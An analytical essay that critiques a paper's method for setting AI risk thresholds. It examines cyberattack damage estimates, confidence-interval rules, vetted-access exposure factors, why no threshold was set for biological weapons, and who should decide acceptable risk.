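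Ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies show how the calculation works. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, which gives $100 billion. A publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of the additional ones succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Ten such calculations add up to $67.9 billion a year. The researchers compare this with the $1 billion damage figure in the California law and conclude that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds an acceptable level.

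The 60% comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts on the simulated network. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the added damage from these break-ins between about $5 billion and $18 billion. An earlier test of the same model produced 3 successes in 10 attempts. The paper also estimates the rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, taken largely from SaferAI's ransomware model. That method gives 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The paper reports the conflict but does not resolve it.

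### How the total moves

The table shows how the total changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The results come from the paper, except for the rows on the 8.4% success rate and on existing attackers, which are calculated from the paper's inputs.

| Assumption | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
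| Break-ins at large companies succeed 8.4% of the time | $52.4 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| Better defences cancel half of the increase in common attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Existing attackers also use AI | about $164 billion |

The last row concerns the assumption that existing attackers carry on as before, under which the calculation applies the higher success rates only to the additional attempts. If existing attackers used the same model, the break-ins at large companies would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion, and the total would more than double.

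Every row is far above $1 billion, and the researchers consider their conclusion about public access robust. It holds when one assumption changes, but not always when several do. If better defences cancel the entire increase in common attacks, break-ins at large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, and the baseline is $100 billion, the added damage is about $0.55 billion. All three values appear in the paper, although nothing suggests that they are likely to be right together.

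The conclusion depends most on the assumed growth in attempts, which ranges from 2% to 20%. The total would fall below $1 billion if every increase were 68 times smaller, for example 0.3% more phishing instead of 20%. Nobody has measured this growth for a particular model, and the researchers describe all such inputs as illustrative. They also chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack to add up to the $500 billion, so those figures aren't independent evidence.

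The $1 billion limit is also a poor match for the $67.9 billion total. In the law, the limit applies to property damage from a single incident, whereas the total is a yearly sum made up mostly of small frauds. The limit is 0.2% of the baseline, so almost any useful model would exceed it if it helped criminals at all. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

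A model that never completes the simulated attack still adds an estimated $49.9 billion, 50 times the limit, so the dollar estimate gives no support for the paper's choice to set the threshold at the first success in that test. The researchers say that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. They justify it by the change in what models can do, since none had completed the attack before 2026. The estimate is still a reason to care about such attacks.

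A single successful run can trigger the threshold, although the paper's cut-off is meant to prevent this. The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval it specifies, known as Clopper–Pearson, that happens whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. The chance of triggering the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred.

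The estimate is more useful for deciding who should have access. To bring it from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers' exposure factors for vetted customers give $0.32 billion, but factors just over three times as large would put the estimate above $1 billion. The researchers acknowledge that they made up these factors, so the result doesn't show that vetting works. It does show what an auditor should measure, such as how often criminals pass the identity checks and how often users get around a model's refusals.

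### Why biology got no number

For biological weapons, the researchers used the same formula but assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm. They argue that incident records can correct an estimate of cyber damage, but biology has no comparable records. They also found no single biological test that covers the whole path to an attack, still has room for higher scores, and has been checked by independent groups.

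For one possible future threshold, experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of misuse, and a simulation would combine their estimates. AI would cross the threshold if it multiplied the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulation's results. Only gains at the hardest stages would count, mainly those that need materials or practical skill.

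An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this restriction. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, or 0.5% overall. If AI makes the planning perfect, the overall chance rises to 1%. If AI instead raises the chance of carrying out the plan to 10%, the overall chance rises to 5%. The second improvement is clearly more dangerous, and the easier stage has little room left to improve. But the paper overstates this by suggesting that gains at the easier stages leave the overall chance unchanged. Under its own formula, perfect planning doubles the risk in this example, which already reaches the proposed factor of 2. Excluding such gains is safe only if attackers could plan almost perfectly without AI.

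The exercise failed to set a limit because the threshold's main input, expert estimates for the hardest stages, doesn't exist. A company that has to release a model next month can't use a threshold without it. The exercise was more successful as a guide to research, because it identified which estimates are missing. A narrative scenario could also have suggested that practical skill matters, but the formula shows how much a given improvement at each stage would change the result.

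The refusal is less consistent than it looks. The growth in cyberattacks and the exposure factors were also guesses, yet the researchers multiplied them into a total. Righetti published an estimate for biology with similar gaps, and readers could see from the gaps where his judgement mattered most. The cyber threshold was possible because there is a repeatable test of a complete attack, not because the damage estimate was better. If biology had a comparable, safe test, a company could set a threshold for it without knowing the expected number of deaths.

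### Who sets the limit, and which figure counts

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when they decide about a model. This keeps companies from basing a release decision directly on an unreliable estimate, much as the NRC's staff could not use WASH-1400's absolute values as the principal basis for a decision. But the estimate still has to influence where companies set the threshold. It didn't in the harmonized cyber proposal. It apparently did in Anthropic's uplift trial, but the company didn't publish the calculation.

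Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but may express the results in numbers, rough bands or words. They also define risk tiers by a model's abilities, and may add risk estimates to these. This flexibility means that no company has to invent a percentage, but if one reports "unlikely" and another "1% to 3%", a regulator cannot tell which risk is larger.

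Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that society should settle the acceptable level of harm through democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision. Better estimates wouldn't resolve this objection, because even if a risk were known to be exactly 1%, people would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before analysing the risk. A public limit fixed in advance would make it harder for a company to reword a threshold after seeing its own results.

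Any numerical limit also needs a rule about which part of an uncertain estimate to compare with it. Righetti's full report puts the yearly probability of an epidemic in his AI scenario at 1.0%, with a 90% range that extends to almost 13%. Under a 5% limit, the central estimate would pass and the upper end would fail. If regulators use the central estimate, a company gains nothing by admitting uncertainty. If they use the upper end, the company can pass by reporting a narrower range, which encourages false precision. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about numerical scores is most relevant here because the people producing the range also want to release the model. Regulators could reduce the problem by having independent analysts set the range or requiring it to be at least as wide as the spread of outside experts' estimates.
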